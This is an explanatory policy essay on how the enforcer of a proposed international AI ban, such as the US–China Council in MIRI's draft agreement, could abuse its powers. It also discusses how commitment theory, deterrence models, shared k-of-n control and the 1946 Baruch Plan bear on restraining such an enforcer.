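# Constraining the enforcer of an AI ban

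## What could the enforcer of an AI ban do, and what would count as abuse?

An AI ban is a worldwide prohibition on developing artificial intelligence beyond a set limit. Advocates usually aim it at superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, because they think nobody yet knows how to control such a system. A ban needs an enforcer, which could be a state, a group of states or an agency, to detect and stop violations. The enforcer would have to find computer hardware that its owners want to hide and shut down projects that governments may want to protect. It could use the same powers to weaken a rival country, watch domestic opponents, or get ahead in the technology it denies to everyone else. People who propose constraints on the enforcer want to ensure that it uses these powers only to enforce the ban.

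### What a ban would forbid, and where

A treaty that simply outlawed superintelligence would come too late, because by the time anyone could prove that a system met the description, the system would exist. Drafters have to forbid something earlier and easier to measure. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published an example agreement (the MIRI draft) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps that chips perform. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities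 before training it.

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and has to accept monitoring, and below 10²² anyone may train freely. The upper limit is a little under what developers used to train some leading models of 2025 (DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴), so the ban would cover models of a size that companies already build. The draft would also require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025) to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and would need about two years to reach the banned level, so someone who cheated while staying just under the hardware limit would make slow progress.

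Limits on computation alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After five years at that pace, a developer could get the results of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run with about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level where monitoring starts. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, while still allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

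The case for enforcing all this everywhere rests partly on how little time it would take other developers to catch up with the leaders. In 2025, Scher and colleagues roughly estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China both paused but nobody else did, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The case also rests on the belief that a superintelligence out of human control would threaten everyone, whichever country built it. Someone who worries mainly about misuse by particular governments has less reason to want enforcement everywhere.

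Universal reach would also make the enforcer very powerful, since it would have to stop states that never agreed to the ban. The MIRI draft does not require signatories to act against such states, but it does require them to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures by those that do.

### The enforcement tools

Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence services and police locate existing chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power-consumption data, tips from whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site at another party's request. They propose that the enforcer respond to a violator first with diplomacy and sanctions, then with disruption if those fail.

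Narrow AI tools could plausibly make each of these cheaper or more precise. A narrow AI tool does one kind of task, such as finding data centres in satellite images, and does not pursue its own goals across many domains.

| Tool | What the enforcer does with it | What a narrow AI tool could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Follows AI chips from the factory to a declared data centre | Compare sales, customs and shipping records to flag a consignment that never arrived |
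| Surveillance | Looks for undeclared sites and forbidden research | Scan thermal satellite images for buildings that shed heat as a data centre does |
| Cyber operations | Enters a suspect's network to collect evidence or sabotage a training run | Search the cooling system's control software for a flaw that would let the enforcer halt the site |
| Remote shutdown | Disables chips through a mechanism inside them | Tell training from ordinary use, so that the enforcer switches off only the offending machines |
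| Sanctions | Blocks trade, freezes assets, refuses visas | Trace payments through shell companies to the real buyer of a batch of chips |
| Force | Seizes or destroys a facility | Model the effects of a strike, so that planners can pick the power supply over an occupied building |

Remote shutdown is the least developed of the six, because manufacturers would first have to build the necessary hardware into the chips. Scher and colleagues say that methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, and they would begin with inspectors who have physical access to the machines.

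AI helps with detection mostly by adding labour. A satellite agency can photograph far more ground than its analysts can study, and a customs service collects more paperwork than its officers can read. AI that reviews the images and paperwork lets an enforcer search a whole country instead of a list of suspects. The enforcer also needs the cooperation of fewer officials, so there are fewer who might refuse an improper order or report one.

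Cyber operations are harder to do with narrow AI than the enforcer's other tasks. Sorting satellite images takes one skill, but a program that has to find its way through an unfamiliar network, react to defenders and choose its next move needs several. An enforcer might argue that it can only catch violators with an AI that the ban forbids.

### Who might enforce it

One state with a technological lead could try to enforce a ban alone. It could act fast and would need nobody's consent. The main objection is that other parties would have no vote, and the state's promises of restraint may not be reliable. If the MIRI estimate of a six-month lead is roughly right, the state would also have little time to impose a ban on its closest competitor without severe coercion.

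Both proposals outlined below would have the US and China enforce the ban together. Each can monitor the other, and together they have enough influence to bring in most other countries. Other countries might reasonably fear that the two would make agreements at their expense.

An international agency would follow the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It could employ inspectors from many countries and apply one standard to every country, though it would depend on member states for intelligence and any use of force.

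A coalition of middle powers, states below the rank of the two superpowers, would have mainly economic power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Governments with influence over such firms could withhold equipment and impose sanctions, but they could hardly compel the United States or China by force. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, such states could join the governing body if they have specific leverage over AI development.

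The MIRI draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until further development can be made safe, which could take decades. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern by consensus, and a technical body under it would track chips, monitor data centres and update the rules. Both countries would also keep using their own intelligence services to verify compliance. MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles lists the responses to a suspected attempt at superintelligence in order: trade and asset restrictions, visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council and, in the extreme, targeted cyber or military action. The draft's term for sabotage, seizure or military action of this sort is Protective Action. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

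Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026, would slow AI progress. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, outlines it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that each side could audit. Companies would keep training models there under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries would raise together and at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, they would stop at AIs about as capable as the best human minds and use them to help make more powerful systems safe. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a cheater with the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Other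 countries would be close to non-voting observers, and in return would get access to the AIs and a share of the wealth.

The enforcer would become stronger under a slowdown than under a halt. Under a halt, its general-purpose AI would stay roughly as capable as it was on the day of signing, and only its narrow tools would improve. Under Plan A, the enforcing states would be running very large numbers of genius-level AIs within about ten years, and those AIs could also do detective work. The plan's safeguards are that China and the United States advance at the same pace and that everyone in the world can use the resulting systems. These safeguards protect the two countries from each other better than they protect a third country from both.

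### Three abuses, and what is not abuse

Use against rivals means that the enforcer uses its tools against another state to gain an economic, military or political advantage unconnected with the ban. For example, inspectors with the right to enter every large data centre in a competing country might copy its companies' trade secrets for firms at home. Copying them would be an abuse even if the inspections were lawful.

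The enforcer could also abuse its powers against its own citizens. A ban gives a government a lawful reason to know who owns large computers, what runs on them and what certain researchers are doing. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, and they expect governments to check compliance by interviewing researchers and gathering intelligence. A government would be abusing this information if it used it to find out which scientists had been talking to journalists about official misconduct.

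A covert exemption is secret work by the enforcer on the AI it forbids to others. For example, an intelligence agency might keep one data centre off the declared list and train a model there above the limit, believing it needs the model to catch cheats. Open exceptions don't count as covert exemptions. The MIRI draft allows them: the technical body could authorise an oversized training run for a purpose such as medicine, but either member of the Council could veto it. A covert exemption would defeat the ban's purpose, because a dangerous system is no safer when the enforcer builds it. It would also make the other two abuses easier, because the enforcer would be using tools that nobody else could match.

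Scher and colleagues accept that central control of AI hardware, monitoring of training runs and tracking of researchers could serve authoritarian ends. They compare this risk with the outcome they expect without a ban, in which a private company, perhaps with government partners, builds superintelligence and perhaps one to ten people control it. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers a race to superintelligence. It does not settle how much power the enforcer should have, because a ban could be less dangerous than a race and still far more dangerous than it needs to be. They mention multilateral controls, narrow grants of authority and transparency as possible safeguards.

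An enforcer can also do harm without abusing its power. Analysts might mistake the heat from a weather-forecasting centre for a sign of hidden AI training, follow every procedure and have the site disabled. That would be an honest error, and the owner would deserve compensation and an explanation. The enforcer might also bomb a site that really is training a forbidden model, killing some of the staff, after its owners ignored warnings and sanctions. This would be harsh, but the MIRI draft could authorise it. MIRI says states may use force only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives, and they must limit collateral harm, give their reasons in public and stop once the forbidden activity stops. A critic may well think this rule too permissive, but an enforcer who follows it commits no abuse.

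The enforcer commits abuse if it knowingly uses its tools for something other than enforcing the ban, or knowingly breaks the ban itself. Selective enforcement is harder to recognise as abuse. If two countries hide data centres and the enforcer punishes only its rival, the rival did break the ban, but singling it out is abuse. Outsiders can detect this only by comparing many decisions, because motive is hard to establish in a single case. For example, the United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by citing weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist, and people still argue over whether its leaders were mistaken or wanted a pretext.

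### The position in late 2026

No AI ban exists as of December 2026, and nobody has the authority to enforce one. The closest thing to a first step is a set of talks between the United States and China. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The next day, after a state visit by President Xi Jinping, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The name is misleading, since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The Chinese State Council's version uses "AI Dialogue" instead (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

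US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a New York audience in November that the dialogue would cover methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews's longer version of the Straits Times story.

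Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nine days later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A less authoritative source, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reports that the leaders also agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. It adds that Washington tightened restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

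MIRI sketches a gradual path to its agreement, in which the two countries open secure channels between senior officials well before they negotiate verifiable limits on training. The new incident channel resembles those secure channels, but the two governments have announced nothing like the training limits. The incident channel itself is still only an outline. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

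## Why would a dominant state keep its promise of restraint?

Suppose the US–China talks did lead to an AI ban, and the enforcer promised to use its enforcement tools only against violators. Other states might doubt the promise even if they thought the enforcer's current leaders were sincere, because it would have to hold for decades, under unknown future leaders, while the tools improved. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a party cannot credibly promise restraint because it will later gain by breaking the promise and nobody will be able to punish it.

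### Promises and shifting power

The idea comes largely from the study of war. Because war is costly, both sides would nearly always prefer some settlement to fighting, yet states still fight. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) offered two explanations that do not require irrationality. One is that states hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, and so misjudge each other. The other is the commitment problem, which can arise even between states that understand each other perfectly.

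Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce the deal, neither can rely on it. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep a bargain going by threatening to retaliate, but this doesn't work for the gunslingers because the first breach would kill the person who needs to retaliate.

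A rising power faces a milder version of the same problem. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia's army would soon be much stronger. Russia might have gained by promising not to exploit that strength in the Balkans, since the promise could have removed a reason to attack it early. Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to give way to further demands, so Russia would have made them, whatever its leaders had intended in 1914.

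In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that both stories depend on a large, rapid shift in power. To illustrate his model with made-up numbers, suppose two states share a territory that yields 1 unit of value a year. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, and a war would destroy a fifth of the value, so a state that fights now can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year. If its rival's chance of winning is about to rise to 0.8, the rival will soon be able to expect 0.64 from a war and will demand at least that much. That would leave the declining state at most 0.36, so it does better to fight at once. Both would have preferred a permanent even split, but the rising state cannot bind itself to accept 0.5 when it will be able to get 0.64. If its chance rose only to 0.7, it could demand 0.56, and the declining state would accept the remaining 0.44. If war destroys a fifth of the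 value and the states care about the future almost as much as the present, peace breaks down once the shift exceeds 25 percentage points.

Fearon concedes that there is never a world government to enforce states' bargains, so its absence cannot explain why some bargains fail and others hold. He also doubts that fear of Russian growth alone caused the First World War, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to take risks they had misjudged. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war between them. The theory is more useful for identifying dangerous promises than for predicting which ones a state will break.

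### Why a ban sharpens the problem

A state that distrusts a stronger rival can normally try to catch up, but an AI ban removes that option in the field where it may matter most. If the enforcer secretly trained a powerful system, the obvious defence would be to build another one, and the enforcer would have the tools to find and stop that project. Its rivals would already have declared their chips and perhaps disbanded their research teams. Scher and colleagues thought a Chinese company would need six months to catch up with a paused United States, but catching up from this position would presumably take much longer.

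If the enforcer secretly exempted itself from the ban and gained a decisive lead, no one could retaliate afterwards. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the race for superintelligence, and concludes that commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it. Rivals who expected the enforcer to break a ban might likewise attack early, or they might refuse to sign. More probably, they would sign and hide some chips as insurance, which would give the enforcer a genuine reason to search harder.

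However, a ban that the enforcer obeyed would prevent the biggest shift in power. Fearon notes that a rising state can make itself safer by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. European states that gained territory in earlier centuries were expected to let others make compensating gains. An enforcer that accepted the same training limits as everyone else would be doing something similar, provided others could verify its compliance through inspections.

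The speed at which power shifts also matters. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. A state that reveals where all its chips are makes a comparable concession, since the information strengthens whoever receives it. Powell discusses a later result of Fearon's in which two states never fight over such concessions if each one changes the military odds only slightly. They may fight if a single concession changes the odds a lot. This is an argument for phasing in a ban, with both sides opening up a few data centres at a time. Phasing would not help against a secret superintelligence project, because its success would cause a large shift all at once.

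### Guards for the guards

Economists often call an arrangement self-enforcing if no participant can gain by changing strategy alone. In his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz objected that they usually count only the strategies that the rules permit. Real people can also cheat, so a rule works only if every illegal move is less attractive than some legal one. The same is true for the people who enforce the rule. If a second guard has to watch the first, a third has to watch the second, and so on without end, but Hurwicz noted that the supply of guards is usually limited.

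Hurwicz thought there were several ways out. Some rules need no guard, such as the one-way exits in car parks that slash the tyres of anyone driving in the wrong direction. A kill switch, which lets a party disable AI chips or a data centre, might work in a similar way. Some officials, whom Hurwicz called "intervenors", are honest and powerful enough to discipline the rest. Voters can dismiss supervisors who tolerate corruption. Finally, guards can watch each other in a circle, where the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third.

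Voters would probably be a weak check on the enforcer of an AI ban. American voters could remove a president who spied on them, but they have less reason to object to spying on foreign companies, and foreigners cannot vote in American elections. Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. Joint enforcement by the United States and China looks more like Hurwicz's circle of guards who watch one another, but with only two guards. Hurwicz adds that the watching must actually make the guards behave honestly. It would not do so if the two states agreed to share the gains from abusing their power, which is roughly what third countries have to fear from joint enforcement.

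Hurwicz admitted that his optimism rested on "casual empiricism". His main example is judicial officials who ran a sting operation against bribe-takers, partly because it would help their careers. An enforcer's foreign critics would lack the courts and police that those officials could count on to finish the job. He also offered Prohibition as a case where enforcement never worked, and thought the outcome depended partly on people's attitudes to the goal. If so, a government that privately thought the AI ban mistaken could not be relied on to uphold it.

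### The case that strong states bind themselves

History gives some support to the view that a dominant state would restrain itself. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, asked what the winners of great wars do with their new power. A winner can dominate the other states, withdraw, or build institutions that limit everyone, including itself. Ikenberry calls this third option strategic restraint. It gives weaker states less to fear and more reason to cooperate. The winner gives up some short-term gains in return for an order that others accept and that may last longer than its lead.

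Ikenberry argues that institutions can restrain a dominant state by limiting the "returns to power". In a constitutional democracy, a party can accept losing an election because the winners cannot use their victory to destroy the losing party. Ikenberry thinks international rules can sometimes give weak states a milder form of this assurance. He traces attempts to build such rules in 1815 and 1919, and finds the fullest example after 1945, when the United States was far stronger than its allies but tied itself to them through NATO, the United Nations and the Bretton Woods economic institutions. The allies did not form a coalition against it, even after their common enemy, the Soviet Union, collapsed.

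An enforcer of an AI ban would have reason to show restraint because it would need customs records, access for inspectors and tips from foreign officials. If it used these to steal trade secrets, governments would stop supplying them and the ban would become harder to enforce. The enforcer would value this help less, and so have less reason for restraint, if narrow AI tools let it find data centres from satellite images or if it believed its technological lead was permanent.

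Ikenberry also argues that democracies can bind themselves more credibly than other states, because outsiders can see how they make decisions and have opportunities to influence them. In 1815, the proposed general security guarantee failed mainly because the states could not make binding commitments. Tsar Alexander's personal and eccentric foreign policy was the clearest sign of this. On that reasoning, China's promises as a joint enforcer would be harder to believe than America's.

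Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book but doubted that such institutions effectively limit a dominant state's power. In *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange between Jervis, Nau and Schweller, Robert Jervis accepted that institutions are too weak to stop a major power whose leaders have decided to break the rules. He thought their more important effect was on what those leaders come to want. An AI ban could change leaders' preferences in this way, but the change would take time and be hard for outsiders to verify. Glaser (2019) objects separately that the wider idea of a liberal international order concentrates on relations among members and neglects their relations with outsiders. An enforcer would have to deal with states that never joined the ban, and it could treat them ruthlessly even if it showed restraint towards its partners.

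The record since 2025 has strengthened the sceptics' case. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* describes how both Trump administrations withdrew from UN bodies and from climate and human-rights agreements. Ikenberry himself told Keith Maben, in *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (2026), that the order had become more likely to collapse and that the administration was trying to dismantle it. He still expected most of the institutions to survive. For example, a president needs an act of Congress to leave NATO formally, but can hollow it out without one. He also expected mistrust of the United States to outlast the administration, because other countries now know that voters can return such a president to office. He thought the country could restore its credibility only if Congress reduced what a president can do by executive order.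 American restraint after 1945 lasted long enough to be worth having, but an AI ban might need to survive several political changes of this kind.

### How the English Crown became believable

A ruler's promises can become more credible when others gain power over the ruler. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) studied this change in seventeenth-century England. In 1617, James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the first year's interest, refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown did not repay them until 1628.

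A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay, and medieval kings mostly did. North and Weingast identify two situations in which concern for reputation was not enough to make them. A king fighting for survival cared little about what lenders would think in ten years. A king who found a richer source of money no longer needed the old one and could rob it. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. An enforcer might likewise break its promise during a war, or after it had learned to manage without its partners.

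After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of loans. Parliament could audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast argue that these limits held for two reasons. Parliament's side had already removed two kings, Charles I and James II, so the threat to do it again was believable. Parliament also agreed to provide enough tax revenue, which removed much of the motive for confiscation and allowed William III to fight a major war against France. Lenders responded quickly, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, while prices rose by less than a quarter.

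Parliament's motives were no nobler than the king's, but it was less dangerous, partly because spending needed the agreement of several bodies and partly because its predecessors had destroyed the royal administrative apparatus in 1641. Many interests opposed building a new one, since even a small one could grow. An AI ban, by contrast, would require a new apparatus with wide powers of search and seizure.

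The explanation has critics. *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (Stasavage, 2002) argues that giving several bodies a veto can make a government more credible, but that the result depends on which interests control those bodies. A veto does not protect lenders if the people who hold it would profit from default. The contrast with earlier reigns may also be less sharp than it looks, because the later Stuarts borrowed over a million pounds before they partly defaulted in 1672.

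It is harder to see who could constrain a superpower as Parliament constrained the Crown. North and Weingast think the opposition would probably have lost the civil war if the English Crown had had a standing army, as the French and Spanish crowns did. Nobody can depose the government of the United States or China from outside, but other states may be able to withhold something they need. An enforcer that depended on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for new chips would be a little like a king who needed taxes.

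### A model of deterrence

Suppose that abusing the enforcement tools brings the enforcer a one-time gain G. Others detect the abuse with probability q. If they do, they punish the enforcer, which then loses L in every period from the next one onwards. The enforcer discounts future losses by a factor d per period. If d is 0.9, a loss next period matters nine-tenths as much to the enforcer as the same loss now.

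The punishment is worth Ld next period, Ld² in the one after, and so on, which adds up to Ld/(1 − d). Since it happens only with probability q, a self-interested enforcer will refrain from abuse if

G ≤ qLd/(1 − d).

The table takes a gain of 30 and varies the rest. The numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | q | L | d | Expected loss | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others can punish hard | 0.5 | 10 | 0.9 | 45 | Yes |
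| Punishment is half as costly | 0.5 | 5 | 0.9 | 22.5 | No |
| Same punishment, better detection | 0.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 36 | Yes |
| Weak punishment, certain detection | 1.0 | 3 | 0.9 | 27 | No |
| Hard punishment, but the enforcer is in a crisis | 0.5 | 10 | 0.8 | 20 | No |

Inspection can raise q, which is enough to restore restraint in the third row but not in the fourth. Once L falls below about 3.3, the enforcer gains from abuse even if everyone is certain to find out, so detection restrains only an enforcer that others can still hurt. For this reason, some proposals would give other parties a kill switch, which could keep L high even if they were much weaker in other ways. The last row represents North and Weingast's king at war, who discounts the future so heavily that a punishment that used to deter him no longer does.

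The formula also assumes that the punishment lasts forever, which may be its most optimistic assumption. If the enforcer could use its gains to escape punishment after five periods, the expected loss in the first row would fall from 45 to about 18. The punishment would have to last at least eleven periods to deter a gain of 30. A covert exemption creates this danger because the forbidden AI might help the enforcer defeat sanctions or replace foreign suppliers.

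*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes the same two levers for a pact between the two countries. Wagman, who formerly chaired the risk group of an international body against money laundering, thinks perfect verification is impossible and that it is enough to ensure that cheating can be detected and would hurt the cheater. This is plausible while each country can seriously harm the other. It is less plausible when there is a single dominant enforcer, or when a small country faces both the U.S. and China.

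The model leaves out several factors that would make restraint more likely than the table suggests. Officials may refuse an improper order because they think it wrong, and domestic opposition parties, courts or journalists may make leaders suffer for abuse even if no foreign state can. Other omitted factors make restraint less likely. Punishing a superpower hurts the states that do it, so each may prefer to leave it to the others. If mistaken accusations lead an enforcer to expect punishment whatever it does, it has less to lose by cheating. The model also treats the enforcer as one person. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose a war that is bad for its country if victory would help it stay in office, and leaders might abuse enforcement tools for the same reason.

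### The Vassal's Wager

Many states could never make L large on their own. A middle power cannot win a race to superintelligence or make the superpowers stop. It may decide that its best option is to ally with one of them and hope that its patron will respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage. Some writers on AI geopolitics call this the "Vassal's Wager".

In an AI race, the vassal bets that its patron will keep control of the AI it builds and that the patron will then behave well. A ban that worked would make the first bet unnecessary, but any state that handed over its chip records and relied on a superpower to enforce the ban fairly would still be making the second. It might have good reasons for hope, such as shared values or a long alliance, but it would be relying mostly on considerations that the deterrence model omits.

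A vassal can make its patron more likely to keep its promise by controlling something the patron needs. The Netherlands and Taiwan are better placed than most because of their part in making chips, although their leverage would shrink if the patron learned to produce the same equipment at home. Other states would have to act together. One proposal would have middle powers form a coalition that restricted trade with countries outside a verified ban and imposed heavier penalties as those countries did more dangerous research. It would take effect once the members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. They would act in unison, so that no member faced retaliation alone. The proposal's designers accept that the coalition would have to act early, because even complete economic isolation might not stop a superpower once it believed superintelligence was within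 reach.

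## Can several states share control over enforcement decisions?

If nobody can reliably punish a dominant enforcer after it acts, other states could insist on a say in its decisions. Under k-of-n control, an action needs the consent of at least k of the n parties that hold authority. A company that requires two of its three directors to sign every large cheque uses 2-of-3 control. The states behind an AI ban could require the same kind of consent for inspecting a site, imposing sanctions or disabling chips.

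### The arithmetic

If using the enforcement tools requires approval from k of the n members, k members have to collude to misuse them. Blocking an action takes n − k + 1 refusals, because n − k refusals would still leave k members to approve it.

The probabilities in the table are illustrative. Members decide independently, each with a 10% chance of supporting a given abuse and a 20% chance of refusing a justified action. In the last column, the justified action is aimed at one of the members, and that member always refuses.

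| Rule | Members needed for misuse | Refusals needed to block | Chance that an abuse succeeds | Chance that a justified action fails | The same, if a member is the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 | 41% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.9% | 6% | 18% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0.001% | 67% | 100% |
| 1-of-2 | 1 | 2 | 19% | 4% | 20% |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 1% | 36% | 100% |

If a council of n members requires k votes to act, any k members can misuse the enforcement tools, and any n − k + 1 can block enforcement, including against themselves. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so unless the council adds members, it can make misuse harder only by making obstruction easier. In a council of two, they add up to three, so a single state can always either act alone or block alone. The smallest council that avoids both problems has three members and requires two votes.

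The least realistic assumption here is that members vote independently. If three of five members are allies who vote with their leader, a 3-of-5 rule lets that leader act alone, just as a 1-of-5 rule would. Rivals such as the United States and China are less likely to collude, except perhaps against a third country that both want to exploit.

### The Executive Council in the MIRI draft

The Executive Council in the MIRI draft starts as a 2-of-2 arrangement, because Article III requires the United States and China to agree on every "proactive" decision. Together they adopt the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint the technical body's Director-General for a four-year term. Either country alone can also veto the technical body's decisions.

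Whether a veto helps or harms the ban depends on what happens when nobody acts. Training runs above a certain size need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. If either refuses, the run does not happen, so the veto protects the ban. It also protects the ban when one country wants to raise the training limit and the other does not. But the veto can harm the ban when the limit needs to be lowered. The Director-General can lower it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If a new algorithm made the old limit unsafe, either country could bring that limit back by withholding its consent.

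The veto is most likely to shield a violator in a dispute. Under Article XI, any party may complain about another, which then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complainant can ask the Council to step in. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Action.

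Articles III, XI and XIV do not require a member to stand aside when a case concerns its own conduct. The draft does not define "proactive", but a finding of violation presumably counts as proactive. If so, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. If Japan produced good evidence of a hidden American data centre and China accepted it, the United States could still vote no, and there would officially be no violation.

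The draft has a much looser rule for force. Any party with credible evidence may take Protective Action without a prior vote, subject to conditions and a later review by the Council. A founder that attacked a site on a pretext could then veto the finding that it had done so. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from acting as it thinks its security requires, and they set short deadlines in the hope that states will wait for a ruling. This is realistic, but the consensus rule therefore restrains what the founders do jointly much more than what either does alone.

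The Council also controls amendments to the treaty, which take effect under Article XIV once the Council's members agree to them. Other parties can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. The two founders could therefore decide that the treaty's purpose required a higher training limit for their own laboratories and leave everyone else's limit unchanged. A country that objected could withdraw, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and would remain exposed to Protective Action.

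Scher and colleagues give mostly practical reasons for this design. No AI agreement would work without the United States and China, and they expect powerful countries to join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests. A small Council can revise the rules faster as the technology changes, while requiring consensus makes it hard to weaken them under short-term pressure. The Council could also invite selected countries to join debates and see sensitive information, but not vote.

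The proposal also addresses the problem of a founder using its veto to protect itself. The technical body would have to give both founders everything it learned, to support their own verification efforts. If the United States vetoed a Council declaration that it had violated the ban, China would still know what the technical body had found. Other countries would have no such guarantee and would depend on their own intelligence services and on whatever the technical body or the founders chose to share.

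### The Baruch Plan

Governments faced a similar problem in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had agreed the previous December to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, but insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, while the General Assembly decided by majority and most of its members were closer to Washington than to Moscow.

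The first detailed American plan came in March 1946 from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as the panel's main expert. The consultants thought inspection alone would not be enough, so they wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The Authority would have spread its plants among several countries so that none would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The planners left out punishment because they did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

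Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman had chosen as chief negotiator, put punishment back into the plan. In his speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he proposed that the Authority own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, license and inspect the rest, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. He argued that the Authority could not recognise misuse unless it led the world in atomic knowledge, and that its monopoly would make inspection easier, since any dangerous plant in other hands would be an obvious violation. An enforcer of an AI ban might defend its own research in the same way, but Baruch's Authority would have recruited its staff internationally as far as possible.

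The UN Charter allowed the Security Council to punish a country only if the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, France and China all agreed. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic violations, with "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The treaty would fix penalties in advance for offences such as seizing one of the Authority's plants or possessing a bomb illegally. The main reason was the lack of time for debate, since Baruch estimated that a country could build a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

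The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working and the penalties were in place. It would then stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes this as a guarantee to eliminate the whole stockpile. But according to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946), Admiral Turner told Baruch's team in August that the country had made "no definite commitment to destroy" its bombs, and worried that the public believed otherwise. General Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the stages leading up to disposal would take at least five years.

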